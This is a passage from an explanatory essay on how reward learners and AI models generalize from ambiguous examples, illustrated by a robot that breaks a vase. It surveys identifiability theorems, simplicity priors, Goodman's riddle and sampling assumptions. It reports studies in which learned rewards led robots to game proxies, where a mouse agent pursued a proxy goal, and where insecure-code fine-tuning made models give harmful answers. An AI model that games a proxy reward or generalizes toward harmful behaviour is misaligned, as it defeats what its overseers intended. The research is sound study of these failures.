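The theorem applies to any data source that is unaffected by redistribution, including optimal and noisily rational behaviour. Noisy comparisons of fragments and an owner's direct labels of outcomes are safer in this example because they determine the reward of a break and the reward of no break separately. But no source in the table helps if the new dynamics lead to an outcome that was impossible before.

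The result also requires that the reward can depend on the successor state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed among successor states. But then the penalty for squeezing past has to be the same whether or not the vase breaks, which is a strange restriction for a penalty on side effects. A designer can often avoid this restriction by adding states that record the outcome, provided there are data about those states.

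Even with that restriction, some ambiguity survives. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, presents the known result that noisily rational behaviour determines such rewards only up to shaping, in the form

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

The average in this formula uses the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the extra terms may no longer cancel, and two rewards that had the same best route can end up with different ones.

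Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, tries to learn which part of its reward is only shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the robot's, and splits the score the classifier uses into a reward and a shaping potential. Kang finds that this removes the shaping ambiguity and gives a reward that transfers only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact optimum.

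The results so far concern changed probabilities. If the robot can reach very different states in the new environment, Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible and that the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some candidates over others that fit equally well. The drinking glasses are such a case, so the robot's behavior near them depends on how its learner fills in the mask.

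### Unlimited data and well-modelled people

These theorems describe the limit of infinite data, while the robot has one penalized example and one permitted one. Anything that unlimited data leaves open also remains open after a few labels, but the theorems don't establish how much more is left open when there are only a few. Skalse and colleagues list that as a question for future work.

The theorems also assume that people produce data in the way the learner expects. Suppose the owner presses the wrong button in 2% of comparisons, however bad the damage is. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 will treat these mistakes as information about her preferences. For anything she dislikes, it will calculate a reward of log(0.02 / 0.98), or about −3.9. A broken vase and a scuffed rug then get the same penalty, and more data will make the learner more confident in this error.

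Skalse and Abate call the assumption of correctly modelled behaviour unrealistic, and the reassuring result about fixed environments no longer holds under one common departure from it. The standard model has people discount the future exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Behavioural research suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, so that a day's delay matters more when it starts today than when it starts next year. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behaviour of such people generally doesn't contain enough information to identify even the correct optimal policy. An impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann shows that learning a person's goals and her irrationality from the same behaviour is harder still.

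### Modelling what the owner thinks happened

A person can also give misleading feedback because she misperceived what the robot did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model what the person believes happened. They assume that she assigns a value to each of a set of features and scores an outcome by adding up these values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. Her feedback uses the same values but applies them to the features she believes are present.

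Take three features from the vase example: glass broke, a vase broke, the robot touched something blue. Call their values w_glass, w_vase and w_blue. The owner gives the broken blue glass vase a score of −10, so

w_glass + w_vase + w_blue = −10.

The moved stool has none of the features, so her approval of it adds no information. If she then gives a broken clear drinking glass −10 as well, w_glass must be −10, and the other two weights must sum to 0. They could both be 0, or they could be −4 and +4. If she also gives the robot 0 for pushing a blue cushion aside, w_blue is 0, so w_vase is also 0 and the rule is "do not break glass".

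For the general case, Lang and Forré give a formula for the remaining ambiguity:

Amb = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

E maps the values of the features to the person's feedback, and its kernel, ker(E), contains every change to the values that leaves all her feedback the same. V is the set of values the designer considers possible. Λ maps each change in ker(E) that V allows to its effect on the scores of what really happened. The ambiguity vanishes when all of these effects are zero. This is guaranteed if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features she believed were present in the outcomes she judged. Once she has judged the vase, the drinking glass and the cushion, this condition holds for all combinations of the three features.

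Prior knowledge can replace some of the judgments. In one example, a learner needs a child's scores for four stories to find out how much she likes each of four features, such as scariness and moral lessons. Three stories are enough if the designer already knows that her values for scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite. Similarly, an owner who has said that colour doesn't matter doesn't need to judge the cushion.

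Requiring penalties to be sums over separate features is a strong restriction, and it removes much of the ambiguity here. When any pattern of penalties was possible, three labels left 8,192 candidates. But the restriction can also rule out the penalties the owner wants. Suppose the owner would score a broken drinking glass, a broken ceramic vase and a broken glass vase at −10 each. No set of feature values fits these scores, because the sum for the glass vase would be −20. The designer can add "a glass vase broke" as a fourth feature, but the robot then needs another informative example. With one feature for every outcome, the restriction is gone, and the labels again leave the penalty for each unlabelled outcome undetermined.

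The owner's beliefs matter when they are wrong. Suppose she hears the drinking glass shatter from the next room, mistakes it for a plastic cup and doesn't object. A learner that treats her silence as approval of breaking the glass sets w_glass to 0 and attributes the earlier penalty to the vase's shape or colour. A learner with access to her belief treats her as having judged an outcome with none of the three features, so it correctly learns nothing about glass.

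Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. A reviewer misses a security vulnerability, so her feedback is compatible with a scoring rule that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding a second program, in which she notices the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity, even though she still misjudges the first.

However, the learner needs exact scores and an accurate account of which features matter to the owner, which features each outcome actually has, and what she believes about each thing she sees. Lang and Forré accept that nobody will know a person's beliefs so precisely, and they show that a broader model can stand in for the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If a designer isn't sure whether the owner thinks in terms of material, shape or colour, the safe choice is to include all three. But the broader model always has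 at least as much ambiguity, so the owner may have to judge more outcomes. Lang and Forré propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this in experiments.

### Assumptions that select one reward

Some researchers keep every reward that fits, so a robot can pick the action with the smallest worst-case loss across them. Others add an assumption that narrows the possibilities, ideally to a single reward.

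The clearest uniqueness theorem in Kang's notes comes from econometrics. It assumes that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor, and the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. For the robot, this might be standing still, with a reward of 0. The learner can use the ratios between the demonstrator's action probabilities to compute how much better or worse every other action is than standing still, counting later rewards. The anchor's known reward then fixes the value of each state. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from each action's total value leaves its immediate reward, so only one reward function fits.

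The anchor removes the ambiguity from shaping, but the theorem needs the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state. In a house without drinking glasses, nobody can observe how often the demonstrator would risk breaking one. A wrong anchor is also a problem. If the owner hates having the robot stand in the hallway, the learned reward will still fit her behaviour in the old house, but it may favour bad actions after the layout changes.

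Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use assumptions about simplicity instead. They study rewards that can change over time, which increases the ambiguity because every state can have a different potential at each time step. With a sparsity prior, they look for the reward that changes at the fewest time steps. They also use a rank prior, which favors rewards built from the fewest underlying features and doesn't require the designer to supply those features.

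For the sparsity prior, they give an efficient algorithm that provably finds a reward with the fewest possible changes. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period of constant reward until no constant reward fits the demonstrator's policy, then starting a new period. Minimizing the number of features directly is much harder, so they minimize the nuclear norm, a standard substitute that adds up the singular values of the table of rewards over time.

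In a five-by-five grid with five hidden reward changes, the algorithm found all five when it had the demonstrator's exact policy or eight million trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found only about one on average. Rewards learned with the rank prior also transferred well to two grids with altered dynamics, where they produced behaviour closer to that of the true reward than two earlier methods did.

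Neither prior guarantees a unique answer. The algorithm for the sparsity prior provably finds a reward with the fewest changes, but other rewards may have equally few. The rank prior can leave many ways to divide the same reward into features. Both methods assume a noisily rational demonstrator and known dynamics, so they don't apply to a few labels on broken objects.

Even with perfect demonstrations, assuming that the reward changes rarely or has low rank wouldn't determine which rule to learn from the vase. "Do not break glass", "do not break vases" and "do not touch blue objects" all stay the same over time, and each needs only one underlying feature, so each has rank 1. Minimizing the nuclear norm does break ties, but it favours smaller rewards. If the data don't cover drinking glasses, it would set the penalty for breaking them to zero.

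## Whether simplicity or built-in preferences pick the intended property

A preference for small rewards is one version of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Many learning algorithms rely on some form of this principle. It seems to let a learner choose among the rules about glass, vases and blue objects without asking the owner anything more.

The argument needs three assumptions:

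- All three rules fit the examples equally well, so the examples cannot decide between them.
- One rule is simpler than the others, by a measure that does not depend on an arbitrary choice by the designer.
- Owners are more likely to mean a simple rule than a complicated one.

If all of these hold, the robot should act on the simplest rule. The three rules fit equally well by definition, because all three are candidates. Owners also plausibly mean simple rules, since they have to remember them and explain them to guests, but a designer can check this only by asking people. Most of the difficulty is in finding the measure of simplicity.

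### Why more of the same example does not help

Repeating an example rules out no candidates, and it doesn't change their relative weights either. This follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how a learner should combine examples with a prior, the weight it gives each candidate before it sees them. For two competing rules,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the owner's labels under one rule divided by their probability under the other. Suppose the robot initially considers the glass rule twice as likely as the vase rule. Under either rule the owner is certain to object to a broken blue glass vase, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. They are still 2 to 1 after the robot breaks a thousand such vases, because each objection multiplies the odds by 1.

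Occasional slips don't change this if they are equally likely under both rules. With a 2% slip rate, each objection has probability 0.98 under either rule, and the two numbers cancel.

The calculation assumes that accidents determine which outcomes the owner judges. If she picks examples to illustrate her rule, narrower rules can become more probable relative to broader ones. Otherwise, the robot's choice between the two rules depends entirely on its prior.

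### Simple in which vocabulary?

The easiest measure to compute is the number of features a rule requires. With the same four features as before, the simplest rules that fit the broken vase and the moved stool require one feature each:

- do not break anything
- do not touch glass
- do not touch vases
- do not touch blue objects

"Do not break glass" and "do not break vases" each require two features, so a robot that prefers rules with fewer features rejects both. If it chooses at random among the tied rules, it has a one-in-four chance of deciding that the owner cares about blue.

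Suppose the designer had recorded "glass broke" and "a vase broke" as single features, as in the simplified forest earlier. The three original rules then tie, because each requires one feature. Only the designer's list has changed, not the vase or the owner's view.

A more careful list of features doesn't remove the problem, as Goodman showed with his invented word "grue". The University of Notre Dame course notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* define an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

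The same trick works on the vase. Call an object *glase* if it came into the house before Friday and is glass, or came later and is a vase. Call it *vass* if it came before Friday and is a vase, or came later and is glass. The broken vase had been in the house for years, so it was glass, a vase, glase and vass. "Do not break glase objects" therefore fits the example. A robot with this rule protects the owner's present drinking glasses but not any she buys next week.

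Counting the words in a definition can't show which words are basic, because the count depends on which words one starts from. "Glase" seems more complicated than "glass" to us because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "glase" and "vass" as basic words would need "glass" defined as "glase if it came before Friday, and vass if it came later". To them, "do not break glass" would be the rule with a strange date in it.

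According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman concluded that learning from experience requires a distinction between projectible and non-projectible predicates. A predicate is projectible if its past instances support predictions about new ones. A designer who writes a feature list makes that distinction in advance, usually without noticing.

### Measuring rules in bits

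Kolmogorov complexity is a more general measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in L that outputs x. A description-length prior gives each candidate x a weight proportional to 2^(−K_L(x)), so every extra bit halves the weight. No algorithm can compute K_L for every x, and practical learners use rougher substitutes, such as the size of a decision tree.

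The measure still depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal programming languages L and M, there is a constant c such that

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This holds because an interpreter for M can be written in L. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in M makes it a program in L, so K_L(x) exceeds K_M(x) by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with the languages swapped, so c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

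A fixed constant hardly matters for long enough objects, but it can determine which of several short rules about vases counts as simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. One could choose a language in which the program for the desired answer is the single character 0.

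Suppose the glass rule takes 20 bits in one language and the vase rule takes 23. The prior odds are then 2³, or 8 to 1, in favour of glass. In another language the glass rule takes 24 bits and the vase rule 20, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of vases. Each rule's length differs by at most 4 bits between the two languages. An interpreter is usually much longer than that, so the theorem permits far larger reversals.

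Evidence can overcome the constant, but only if it comes from cases where the two rules disagree. Objections to broken blue glass vases don't change the odds, however many there are, because both rules penalize breaking them. Suppose the prior favours the vase rule by 20 bits, or about a million to one, and the owner presses the wrong button 2% of the time. Each time she objects to a broken drinking glass, the odds shift toward the glass rule by a factor of 0.98/0.02 = 49. If her slips are independent, four such objections shift the odds by a factor of 5.8 million, enough to outweigh the prior.

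A description-length prior may not favour general rules over memorization when there is only one example. Naming one of the 16 outcomes takes 4 bits. Listing the features a rule requires also takes 4 bits, one for each feature, so memorizing "a broken blue glass vase is bad" is as short as any general rule. Once the owner has objected to all four kinds of glass breakage, memorizing them takes 16 bits, while "do not break glass" still takes 4. The prior starts to favour general rules when the examples vary, which is also when the examples begin to rule out candidates without the prior.

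### Simplicity and irrational people

So far we have assumed that the owner's objection is a direct report of what she dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that cannot assume this. It observes a person's behaviour and has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all her biases and mistakes. They assume the learner knows her policy π perfectly in every state and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

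Without further assumptions, every reward function R fits the observed policy π, because a planner could ignore R and always return π. Acting cautiously doesn't protect the learner either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever policy a robot chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible, where regret is the shortfall from the best total reward it could have earned.

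A preference for simple pairs is the obvious remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails, using three peculiar explanations of a person who always walks around the vase:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner outputs this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each step she actually takes and 0 for any other, and she always takes the step with the highest immediate reward.
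- She gets −1 for each step she actually takes and 0 for any other, and she always takes the step with the lowest immediate reward.

All three peculiar pairs are nearly as short as the shortest fitting pair. A program that contains a fitting pair can produce π by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three. If the language can express these operations in at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the shortest fitting pair.

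The proof also covers reversed preferences. Any fitting pair (p, R) produces the same behaviour as (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The two pairs also have nearly the same length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an owner who dislikes broken glass and acts sensibly from one who loves it and reliably acts against her own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the peculiar ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and the same person may answer differently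 when the order of the questions changes.

One objection to the conjecture about the reasonable explanation is that such an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The peculiar pairs would then be slightly longer than it. Similarly, one could describe the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a single "law" that lists every event, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws. The objection weakens the conjecture but doesn't affect the result about reversed preferences, which holds however long the reasonable explanation is.

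In the vase example, if the robot assumes that an outcome the owner marks as bad has a penalty, it has already fixed the planner and can rule out the possibility that she secretly loves broken glass. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no observation of her behaviour could establish it.

However, the assumption doesn't help the robot choose between the rules about glass, vases and blue objects, because an honest and perfectly rational owner could mean any of them. The theorem about irrational agents therefore concerns a different ambiguity, which returns when the robot has reason to doubt the label. For example, if the owner objected mainly because the crash startled her, a robot that takes her at her word will attribute her objection to the object instead of the noise.

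### Categories that learners share

Goodman's answer to his riddle was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so they should go on projecting "green". By the same test, they should prefer "glass" to "glase".

Philosophers have offered counterexamples to this theory, and an obvious worry is that a word's history has no bearing on the color of the next emerald. The worry is weaker for the vase, because the robot is trying to predict a person, and people make their rules out of words they already use.

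John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has made a bolder claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical object don't affect anything far away. The exact positions of a vase's molecules don't affect what happens in the next room, but the vase's shape, material and location may. According to the hypothesis, a small summary captures nearly everything that matters at a distance, and many kinds of learner, including people, will arrive at roughly the same summaries. If so, a capable robot would learn the concept of glass without a designer's help, and the owner's label would only have to identify that concept.

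Either idea is a good reason to ignore "glase", but neither helps much in choosing among the original three rules, because "glass", "vase" and "blue" are all old words and useful summaries. Two learners could share every concept and still disagree on which one the owner's objection was about.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested whether learners share their concepts, using a small world where the right answer was known. They pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks saw each city only as a code and never received its coordinates. They all had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data.

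Yang and Park then gave every network a shorter round of training (fine-tuning) on a new task, which was to calculate the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In every training problem, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. A network could solve these problems with either a single map of the world or two separate maps. Problems that mixed cities from the two regions could show which it used.

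On new problems of the familiar kind, the median network was right 89% of the time. On mixed problems, the networks' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 reached 30%. Their pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, so this standard measure of training success was little help in predicting their accuracy on mixed problems.

The cause was the networks' internal representations of the cities. When Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates in a separate version of the experiment, accuracy on mixed problems rose from 17% to 90%. With shuffled coordinates, it stayed at 17%. They also trained two poor networks to copy a good network's internal representation, and the poor networks' accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good network's outputs produced no similar improvement.

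These results support part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since networks with a good map extended the task in the intended way. But they count against the idea that learners with the same data reliably find that map. Larger networks may converge better. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Yang and Park again found differences between versions trained with different random seeds. Copying a strong version's representation into a weak one raised the weak version's accuracy on questions that combine two known facts from 22% to 40%.

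### Reward models with two properties to choose from

Reward learning from human comparisons has the same problem, even with a lot of data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons between pairs of behaviours, trained a neural network to predict which behaviour was better, and then trained a robot to maximize the network's score.

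| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot should have reduced the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon was in front of the face, where the distance and the signed difference in position shrink together. The learned reward used the signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. The new comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training ones and contained few cases that could have exposed the mistake.

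In the reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the robot's bad behaviour and 3.4 for good behaviour, so poor optimization doesn't explain the failures. The robot had learned to fold its arm and spin because the training data contained a slight correlation between speed and reward.

Speed was a distractor in this task, a feature that the true reward doesn't use, like the colour of the vase for an owner who cares about glass. When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors from the reaching task, performance improved drastically. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the true reward also depended on the spoon's position and the network had used it in the wrong way. In the scratching task, adding a feature that directly recorded a successful scratch made a large difference, although the network could already have worked this out from its inputs.

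Chance can decide which property a reward model learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds to study this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one, the agent should pick up a key, and during training most keys are yellow and most other objects are not. In another, it should cross a strip of lava to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and calms when it stops, so calm water usually means the agent has arrived.

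They ran each method five times on every task. A method's average score depended mainly on how many of its five runs rewarded the misleading feature. The standard method's return on the lava task averaged 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs succeeded and others failed badly. A designer who trains only one reward model could get either result.

### What GPT-3 made of ambiguous prompts

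Language models can also learn from a few examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of learning in two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, the texts labelled 1 might be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews. The researchers then tested each model on 1,200 texts for which the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answer matched each feature's prediction.

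Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over the other features of reviews, such as length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food". This is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, although two models from the same family are weak evidence of convergence.

The base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, differed on other tasks. One dataset is normally used to test whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. When the labels in the prompt also matched the kind of text, government documents or fiction, davinci followed the kind of text in 87.9% of the test cases where the two properties disagreed. Text-davinci-002 did so in only 28.7% and otherwise followed the implication. Both models' prompts had the same kind of ambiguity, so the reversal came from their earlier training. Neither model had a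 clear preference in tests with toxic comments.

Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models toward the less usual feature. Across the datasets, text-davinci-002 followed that feature in 30.5% of separating cases. Replacing half of the 16 examples with separating ones raised this to 51.6%, and a written instruction raised it to 54.7%. Adding a short explanation after each example raised it the most, to 64.3%.

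The results behind these averages differed widely between features. GPT-3 followed the government-or-fiction feature 95.5% of the time when the labels named the kind of text instead of being 0 and 1. When the intended feature was whether the two sentences shared words, it followed that feature only 51.9% of the time, even with eight separating examples. In the earlier calculations, one correct label on a separating case permanently eliminated a rule, whereas GPT-3 still often followed the other feature after seeing eight.

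### Extra input channels and rare separating cases

How a designer encodes a feature can also determine which property an agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In one environment, the cheese usually sits on a dish during training, so going to the dish usually earns as much reward as going to the cheese. "Go to the dish" is a proxy goal, a goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the intended one.

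They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing maze, such as one with the cheese away from the dish, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy is suboptimal for the true goal.

Their first theorem explains why a few distinguishing mazes may not be enough. Suppose distinguishing mazes make up a fraction α of the training mazes, and the total reward in any maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the dish loses nothing in the other mazes, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average reward, it may stop at this one whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, the training objective doesn't rule this policy out when α is 1% and ε is 2%.

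In the experiments, with ordinary training on randomly generated mazes, the mouse reliably went for the cheese instead of the dish once about 1% of the mazes distinguished between the two goals. Two other environments needed about 10%, one where the cheese was usually in the top left corner and one that involved collecting keys to open chests.

The goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the dish are symmetrical except in how the mouse receives its input. The main experiment used one input channel for the cheese's position and six identical ones for the dish's. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only one channel for the dish, ordinary training became fairly robust even with very few distinguishing mazes. The extra channels carried no new information about the maze, but they made the mouse more likely to pursue the dish.

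The simplified forest from the vase example behaves similarly. With three features, about a third of its trees used colour. If the camera software records colour six times, there are eight features, and trees that break ties at random will use colour 75% of the time. The average penalty for pushing the blue cushion aside then rises from 3.3 to 7.5, and the prediction by majority vote changes from 0 to 10. For a broken drinking glass, the average penalty falls to 1.25.

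Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that search for mazes where the mouse does much worse than it could and train on those more often. In the maze with cheese in the corner, these methods worked when only 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. But they need a correct reward for every maze they find. In the house, someone would need to have already told the robot how bad it is to break a drinking glass.

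### The same examples at different points in training

A large language model's built-in preference can change during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OLMo3, which are copies of the open model saved at successive points in its pretraining. One of their tests is a list of solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. These examples fit both "do the calculation" and "add one to the previous answer", but the two rules give different answers to the final problem.

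After 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter model did the calculation correctly 81% of the time. At 2.19 trillion tokens it scored 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout, so a developer checking only those would have missed the drop.

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. The swings remained when they measured the probabilities of the two answers instead of counting correct ones. One more training step barely changed the model's behaviour, even with a large step size, which suggests that each checkpoint has a definite preference. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. The researchers suspect that different mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining may determine which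 one dominates.

Earlier research found that a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. These training examples fit both a narrow lesson about code and a broad one about how to treat people. Wen and colleagues also gave this fine-tuning to a series of checkpoints. Some became more likely to choose harmful answers, and others became slightly safer.

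The 7-billion-parameter model often stayed with the superficial pattern throughout pretraining. The larger model did the intended task more often and behaved more consistently across datasets, but the consistency was limited. In a test with reversed sentiment labels, the correlation between results on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43.

Developers can influence these preferences. When Wen and colleagues continued pretraining on data chosen to encourage calculation, the model settled on calculation, and data chosen to encourage pattern-matching had the opposite effect. Nearly everyone would agree on which to encourage for arithmetic. There is no such agreement on what a penalty for breaking a vase means, so even a developer with full control over the bias would still need to know what owners mean by it.

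### Checking a bias against people

Any of these biases will determine what the robot protects. A robot that favours materials will protect the drinking glasses, and one that favours types of object will protect the ceramic vase. A designer can test whether either choice matches what owners want protected.

Suppose 100 owners have all objected to a broken blue glass vase, and each now judges a broken drinking glass and a broken white ceramic vase. If 70 object only to the drinking glass, a bias toward generalizing by material will suit most households like theirs. The designer could use these proportions as the prior instead of counting features or bits.

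The test has to include cases where the intended property and the alternatives lead to different penalties. Tien and colleagues trained reward models that were at least 92.8% accurate on comparisons like those in their training data, but this accuracy was a poor guide to how the robots would behave. The designer should also test the exact model that will run the robot, since a checkpoint from slightly earlier or later in pretraining may learn something else from the same labels.

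Even a well-tested prior describes only owners in general. In this example it would be wrong about 30 of the 100 owners, who made the same objection to the blue glass vase as everyone else.

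## What the choice of examples reveals

All 100 owners objected to the same outcome, but their objections could have arisen in different ways. In one house, the robot knocked over a blue glass vase and the owner complained. In another, the owner showed the robot a photograph of a broken blue glass vase to teach it a rule. She could have shown any outcome that her rule forbids, so her choice of this one is evidence about the rule. The first owner made no such choice, and the accident would have happened whatever that owner's rule was.

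### Strong and weak sampling

Psychologists call it strong sampling when someone picks examples from a class to show what belongs to it, as with the photograph. Under weak sampling, events happen for unrelated reasons and someone labels them afterwards, as with the accident. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) extended an older theory of how people generalize from a single example so that it also covered several examples, and strong sampling became central to later work.

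*Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) explains the difference with a scientist who wants to know which animals have some property. There are twenty kinds of animal, five of them mammals, and he thinks that either all twenty have the property or only the mammals do. Suppose he picks an animal at random, gets a lion, and finds that it has the property. Lions would have the property under either hypothesis, so the test doesn't help him choose between them. Now suppose a colleague has already tested every animal and put those with the property in a room. The scientist picks one at random from the room and gets a lion. The chance of that was 1 in 5 if only mammals have the property and 1 in 20 if all the animals do, so the lion favours the mammal hypothesis by 4 to 1.

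The same reasoning works for penalties. Let |h| be the size of a rule h, meaning the number of outcomes it penalizes. Under strong sampling, the owner draws each example at random from those outcomes, so each has probability 1/|h|. If she draws n examples independently, their joint probability is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

when h penalizes all of them, and 0 otherwise.

Under weak sampling, only the label depends on her rule, so every rule that fits the labels has a likelihood of 1, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

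For two rules that both fit, strong sampling gives

posterior odds of h₁ over h₂ = (|h₂| / |h₁|)ⁿ × prior odds.

Under the size principle, the smaller rule's advantage over the larger one grows exponentially with the number of examples. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) illustrates this with eight dice rolls: 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. A ten-sided die could produce these rolls, but a four-sided die would be 2.5⁸ (about 1,500) times as likely to produce them.

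### The broken vase under strong sampling

In the world of 16 outcomes, suppose an owner teaching a rule is equally likely to pick any outcome it forbids. "Do not break glass" and "do not break vases" each penalize four outcomes, and "do not touch blue objects" penalizes eight. One broken blue glass vase then has probability 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 under the three rules. With equal priors, their posterior probabilities are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. If the owner shows three such vases, the likelihoods are 1/64, 1/64 and 1/512, and the posterior probability of the rule about blue objects drops to 0.06.

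The last two columns of the table add a fourth rule, "do not break blue glass vases", which penalizes a single outcome.

| Rule | Size | Three rules, one example | Three rules, three examples | Four rules, one example | Four rules, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not break glass | 4 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Do not break vases | 4 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Do not touch blue objects | 8 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
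| Do not break blue glass vases | 1 | – | – | 0.62 | 0.97 |

If the designer counts each combination of features once, the rules about glass and vases have the same size, so they stay tied however many vases the owner shows. If the owner instead picks among actual objects in a house with 20 glass objects and 4 vases, each example favours the vase rule by 5 to 1, and three favour it by 125 to 1. The size of a rule depends on what the designer counts, much as its simplicity depended on the designer's vocabulary.

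The fourth rule is a bigger problem because, once the robot can consider it, three identical examples make it almost certain, and the drinking glasses and the ceramic vase lose nearly all their protection. For the glass rule to be as probable as the fourth rule after three examples, the robot's prior would have to favour the glass rule by 64 to 1. For the two to be equally probable after ten examples, the prior would have to favour it by over a million to one.

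Varied examples work much better. Suppose the owner shows a broken blue glass vase, a broken green glass vase and a broken clear drinking glass. As before, four of the rules that list required features fit: "penalize every touch" (size 16), "penalize breaking anything" (8), "penalize touching glass" (8) and "penalize breaking glass" (4). Weak sampling leaves each at a probability of 0.25. Strong sampling makes the overly broad rules improbable, even though the owner hasn't permitted anything. It raises "penalize breaking glass" to 64/81, or 0.79, and cuts "penalize every touch" to about 0.01.

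This partly avoids the problem of learning from disapproval alone, because an owner who picks her examples at random from the cases the true rule covers would be unlikely to keep choosing broken glass if every touch were forbidden. Navarro, Dry and Lee make the same connection to Gold's theorem in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*: under weak sampling, positive examples alone are not enough to teach some kinds of complex knowledge, but strong sampling makes much more learnable.

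### Causing damage and allowing it

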